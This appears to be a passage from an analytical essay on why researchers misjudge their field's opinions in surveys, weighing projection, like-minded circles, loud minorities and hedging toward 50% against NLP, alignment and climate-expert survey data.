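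The results show that the right prediction can depend heavily on who counts as a colleague. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* compares the answers of a panel of 14 researchers with votes on the EA Forum. One poll asked whether, at the margin, work to prevent astronomical-scale suffering matters more than work on existential risk. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the forum voters −1.2. A reader pointed out that about half the panel worked mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, which is far from typical of alignment researchers. CaML accepted the criticism.

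## Do projection and echo chambers explain the errors?

Neither projection nor echo chambers can explain the largest errors in the NLP survey. Both lead people on opposite sides of a question to err in opposite directions, so their errors tend to cancel in the average. A loud minority could skew the whole field's guesses in the same direction, as could a habit of guessing near 50% when unsure. The published results don't show how much each of these contributed.

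### The largest errors run against projection

People who project use their own view as evidence of what others think. If the 83% who rejected the scaling claim had projected strongly, they would have expected a large majority of their colleagues to reject it too. But on average, respondents expected only 53% to reject it and 47% to accept it. The 17% who accepted it can't have caused much of this error. Even if all of them had guessed the highest band, which counts as 90%, the others' guesses must have averaged about 38%, more than double the actual 17%, to produce the overall 47%.

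This resembles pluralistic ignorance but does not quite meet the strict definition, because the average guess was still that slightly more people opposed the claim than supported it. Two other results from Michael and colleagues do meet it, at least on average. In one, 67% of respondents thought most published NLP research was of dubious scientific value, but the average prediction was 48%. In the other, 61% thought linguistics or cognitive science would probably inspire at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030, but the average prediction was 42%.

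AE Studio described the misconceptions it found as "false-consensus-effect-style", but this explanation has the same problem. Most of the alignment researchers it surveyed did not expect AGI within five years but thought their community did. Projection would have made them more likely to think the community shared their own view.

Projection also need not bias a group's average guess. Suppose everyone knows the true share but moves their guess a fifth of the way toward their own answer, counting agreement as 100% and disagreement as 0%. On scaling, the 17% who agree would guess about 34% and the 83% who disagree would guess about 14%. The average is still 17%, because a few large overestimates balance many small underestimates. The same is true for any true share *p* and any weight *w* that people give their own answer, since the average guess is (1 − *w*)*p* + *wp* = *p*.

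### Individuals may still have projected

For the same reason, the average prediction can be accurate even if individuals projected. All three invented patterns below would produce the average prediction of 37% on the catastrophe statement.

| Pattern | Guess by the 36% who agreed | Guess by the 64% who disagreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| False consensus | 50% | 30% | 37% |
| No difference | 37% | 37% | 37% |
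| The reverse of false consensus | 30% | 41% | 37% |

Michael and colleagues could tell these patterns apart by averaging the two groups' guesses separately, but they don't report these averages in their paper or its appendices. The consent form promised that only aggregate statistics would become public, and publishing two averages for each statement would keep that promise.

The wording of the catastrophe statement makes the first pattern more likely. In an experiment in *Differential construal and the false consensus effect*, people answered either a general or a specific version of the same question. The false consensus effect was larger for the general version, which left more room for interpretation. Researchers who agreed with the statement because they took "plausible" to mean "possible" may have assumed their colleagues would read it the same way.

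The closest direct test among scientists comes from climate research. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 211 authors of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. These IPCC authors forecast four outcomes and estimated what their peers would forecast. In the last column, 0 would mean no relationship between their own forecasts and their estimates of their peers' forecasts, and 1 would mean that ranking the IPCC authors by either one gives the same order.

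| Outcome | Median own forecast | Median estimate of peers' forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum warming by 2100 | 2.7 °C | 2.7 °C | 0.62 |
| Chance of reaching 3 °C by 2100 | 50% | 50% | 0.72 |
| Year of net zero carbon dioxide emissions | 2075 | 2070 | 0.55 |
| Carbon dioxide removed in 2050 | 5 billion tonnes | 6 billion tonnes | 0.78 |

As a group, the authors judged their peers' views on warming almost perfectly. But both those who expected a lot of warming and those who expected little thought their peers agreed with them, so people at either extreme wrongly believed they were close to the average. The correlations between the authors' own views and their estimates of their peers' views were well above the average of 0.31 in an earlier analysis of 115 studies.

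This is good evidence that researchers can judge their field's views accurately on average even while projecting their own views onto colleagues, and NLP researchers may have done the same when judging views on catastrophe. It doesn't prove that projection caused the correlations, since scientists may also settle on a forecast partly because they believe their peers share it.

Projection can also exist alongside a large shared error. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (2017) draws on six surveys of the public, political elites and intellectual elites in the United States and China. Every group showed an egocentric bias and underestimated support for pro-climate positions.

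### When is projection reasonable?

If a view is common, any one person is more likely to hold it. As Dawes (1999) points out, learning that one person holds a view is therefore evidence that the view is common. When that person is yourself, psychologists call this inference a false consensus effect.

How much your own view should count when you estimate your colleagues' views depends on what else you know. Someone who starts out thinking that every level of support for a claim is equally likely can use Laplace's rule of succession. If *s* out of *n* people agree with the claim, the best estimate of overall agreement is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Two people who know only their own, opposite views should therefore guess 67% and 33%, and neither is reasoning badly. If both also know the views of the same ten colleagues, four of whom agree with the claim, they should guess 46% and 38%. With a hundred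 colleagues, the gap should shrink to about one percentage point.

Almost all the NLP respondents (96%) had attended one of the field's main events in the previous three years. If they had some idea of what the colleagues they met believed, their own opinions should have had very little effect on their guesses.

People tend to give their own opinions too much weight when estimating what others think, even after learning about this bias. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, asked participants to estimate how many people would agree with each of 40 statements from a personality questionnaire. Some participants learned about the bias first, some received feedback on how many people actually agreed, and some had both. All three groups still showed the bias.

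More projection, however, would have made the guesses about scaling more accurate. If respondents had known only their own views and applied Laplace's rule, their average guess would have been 39%, closer to the truth than the actual average of 47%. Either they gave too little weight to their own opinions, or something they had heard about their colleagues misled them.

### Like-minded circles and loud minorities

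Researchers may have formed a false impression of their field from the people around them. People judge what a large population thinks by recalling the views of those they know, which the psychologist Mirta Galesic and colleagues call social sampling. Because friends and colleagues tend to resemble each other, the sample is biased, and people can overestimate how many others agree with them (the false consensus effect) even if they give their own opinion no special weight.

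In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 170 accept the scaling claim and 830 reject it. Each knows 20 others. Supporters tend to know each other, so half of each supporter's contacts are supporters and half are opponents. This gives 1,700 contacts between supporters and opponents. The opponents have 16,600 contacts, so only about 10% of their contacts are supporters. If everyone guesses from their own circle, supporters will guess 50% and opponents about 10%. The average guess will be 17%, which matches the true share of supporters.

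Like-minded circles therefore distort individuals' guesses but not those of the group as a whole, as long as people in both camps have about the same number of contacts. A loud minority can distort the whole group's guesses. Suppose that researchers have no such circles but hear from each supporter four times as often as from each opponent, perhaps because supporters post more or work at laboratories whose papers everyone reads. Supporters will then account for about 45% of the opinions each researcher hears. If researchers treat those opinions as a fair sample, both camps will guess about 45%, close to the 47% in the survey.

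Michael and colleagues suggest in their preprint that something like this happened. Researchers learn about their field from colleagues at the same institution, conferences, invited talks and social media, where prominent or controversial people get more attention. Public excitement about very large models, such as Google's PaLM, may not have reflected what most NLP researchers thought. A minority could easily have shaped impressions of the field through Twitter, since 58% of respondents followed NLP discussions there without often posting and only 18% posted routinely.

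Predictions about linguistics were closer to men's answers than to women's. On average, respondents predicted that 38% would agree that explicit linguistic structure will be necessary to solve some important problems, but 42% of men and 65% of women agreed. Respondents may have been thinking mostly of men in the field. That would explain only part of the error, because men also agreed more than predicted. For example, 57% of men said that linguistics or cognitive science would inspire a leading system, compared with the predicted 42%.

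The loud-minority explanation can fit almost any error. Michael and colleagues also suggest that pessimists are too prominent in public discussion, because 89% of respondents thought NLP research had been good for the world, while the predicted share was only 73%. They add that critics of the field's scientific standards may be too quiet. Both suggestions are plausible, but without a measure of who speaks most, any overestimate can be explained after the fact by saying that the view's supporters were loud.

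Testing the idea requires knowing what respondents hear. Michael and colleagues did not measure whom respondents talked to or what they read, but they did ask how often respondents used Twitter for NLP. If Twitter made support for scaling look greater than it was, the 21% who rarely or never used it for NLP should have predicted less support than everyone else. The paper does not report this comparison.

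Some climate studies have come closer to such a test. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* describes a 2026 study by Tiede and colleagues, in which people who discussed the climate more often and followed more climate news predicted more support for climate action. This fits social sampling, but also projection, because people who care about the climate are likely to seek out such news.

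Wynes and colleagues compared IPCC authors in different areas of expertise, including climate impacts and climate solutions. Authors' own forecasts correlated with their estimates of their peers' forecasts to a similar degree in every group, and the groups' own forecasts differed little. Wynes and colleagues concluded that projection was a more likely explanation than isolation within specialties. That conclusion is reasonable, but an author's closest colleagues could still share an outlook that the rest of the specialty doesn't.

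### Guessing toward 50%

Michael and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation, that people who are unsure guess near 50%. Much of the survey fits this. The average prediction was closer to 50% than the actual result on 23 of the 32 statements, including all 12 on which at least 70% of respondents took the same side. Carbon Brief reports a similar pattern in the climate study, where people strongly underestimated common habits and strongly overestimated less common choices.

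But uncertainty can only pull a guess as far as 50%, and some of the predictions went past it or moved away from it.

| View | Actual agreement | Average prediction | Could guessing toward 50% explain the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough | 17% | 47% | Yes |
| NLP should make more use of other fields | 82% | 53% | Yes |
| Linguistics or cognitive science will inspire a leading system | 61% | 42% | Only 11 of the 19 points |
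| Linguistic structure will be necessary | 50% | 38% | No |
| Most recent research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% | No |

If respondents had simply been unsure about linguistic structure, they would have guessed 50% and been right. They must have had some impression that their colleagues had given up on it.

Uncertainty also doesn't explain why some predictions were closer to 50% than others. On scaling, actual agreement was 33 points from 50%, while the average prediction was three points away. On catastrophe, actual agreement was 14 points away and the average prediction was 13. If respondents had hedged as much about catastrophe as they did about scaling, their average prediction would have been about 49%. The guesses about scaling also varied a lot, so it isn't true that nearly everyone picked the middle band.

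The most likely explanation therefore combines two causes. Respondents seem to have shared a false impression that their field had embraced scaling and lost interest in linguistics, possibly because people with those views were the loudest. Uncertainty then made the errors larger on questions where most of the field was on one side.

### Were the guesses right and the sample wrong?

Some of the apparent errors may come from the sample, which covered only about 5% of the field.

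Michael and colleagues raise this possibility for the question about private firms' influence. In the survey, 77% said that firms had too much influence, while the average prediction was 61%. Most respondents were academics, and 82% of academics agreed, compared with 58% of people in industry. Someone who pictured a field with more industry researchers would have had good reason to guess lower. But if the two groups' answers are typical, agreement would fall to 61% only if about seven in eight researchers worked in industry.

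The prediction about interdisciplinary work would be too low for any mix of industry and academic respondents. The predicted share wanting more of it was 53%, but the actual share was 68% among industry respondents and 85% among academics.

The sample also underrepresented the Asia-Pacific region, which had 26% of ACL members but 8% of respondents, even though the survey team emailed leading authors there and advertised on WeChat. Michael and colleagues chose not to reweight the answers, partly because with so few Asian respondents this would mostly amplify noise. Still, the underrepresentation is too small to explain the error about scaling. Even if every researcher in the region accepted the scaling claim, and everyone else answered as the respondents did, agreement would be below 40%.

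Respondents and the people who didn't take part may differ more in ways that nobody measured. For example, critics of the field may be more willing to take a survey about its controversies. But the prediction of 47% would be right only if about 49% of the people who didn't take part accepted a claim that 17% of respondents accepted, which is possible but hard to believe.

The catastrophe result is less certain, because a much smaller difference would remove the close match between 37% and 36%. Even a random sample of this size could easily be off by five points. Agreement also varied between groups, reaching 46% among women and 53% among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in NLP. A sample with a different makeup could have made the same prediction look several points too low.

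### Measured concern depends on the question

Other surveys show how much a question's wording can change the apparent level of concern about AI risk. AI Impacts says in its methodology *FAQ* that answers to its earlier surveys were sensitive to seemingly unimportant choices of wording, so it keeps asking several versions of some questions.

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely this was to happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely.

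Depending on the version of the question, 38% to 51% of the researchers in that survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A prediction of 45% would therefore have been too high for one version and too low for another.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the NLP survey, 36% found it plausible that AI will cause a disaster as bad as nuclear war this century. The surveys covered different experts in different years, and they also asked different questions. People can think that researchers should be concerned about a risk without finding a disaster on that scale plausible this century. A researcher who knew Field's result could still have badly misjudged how colleagues would answer the NLP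 survey.
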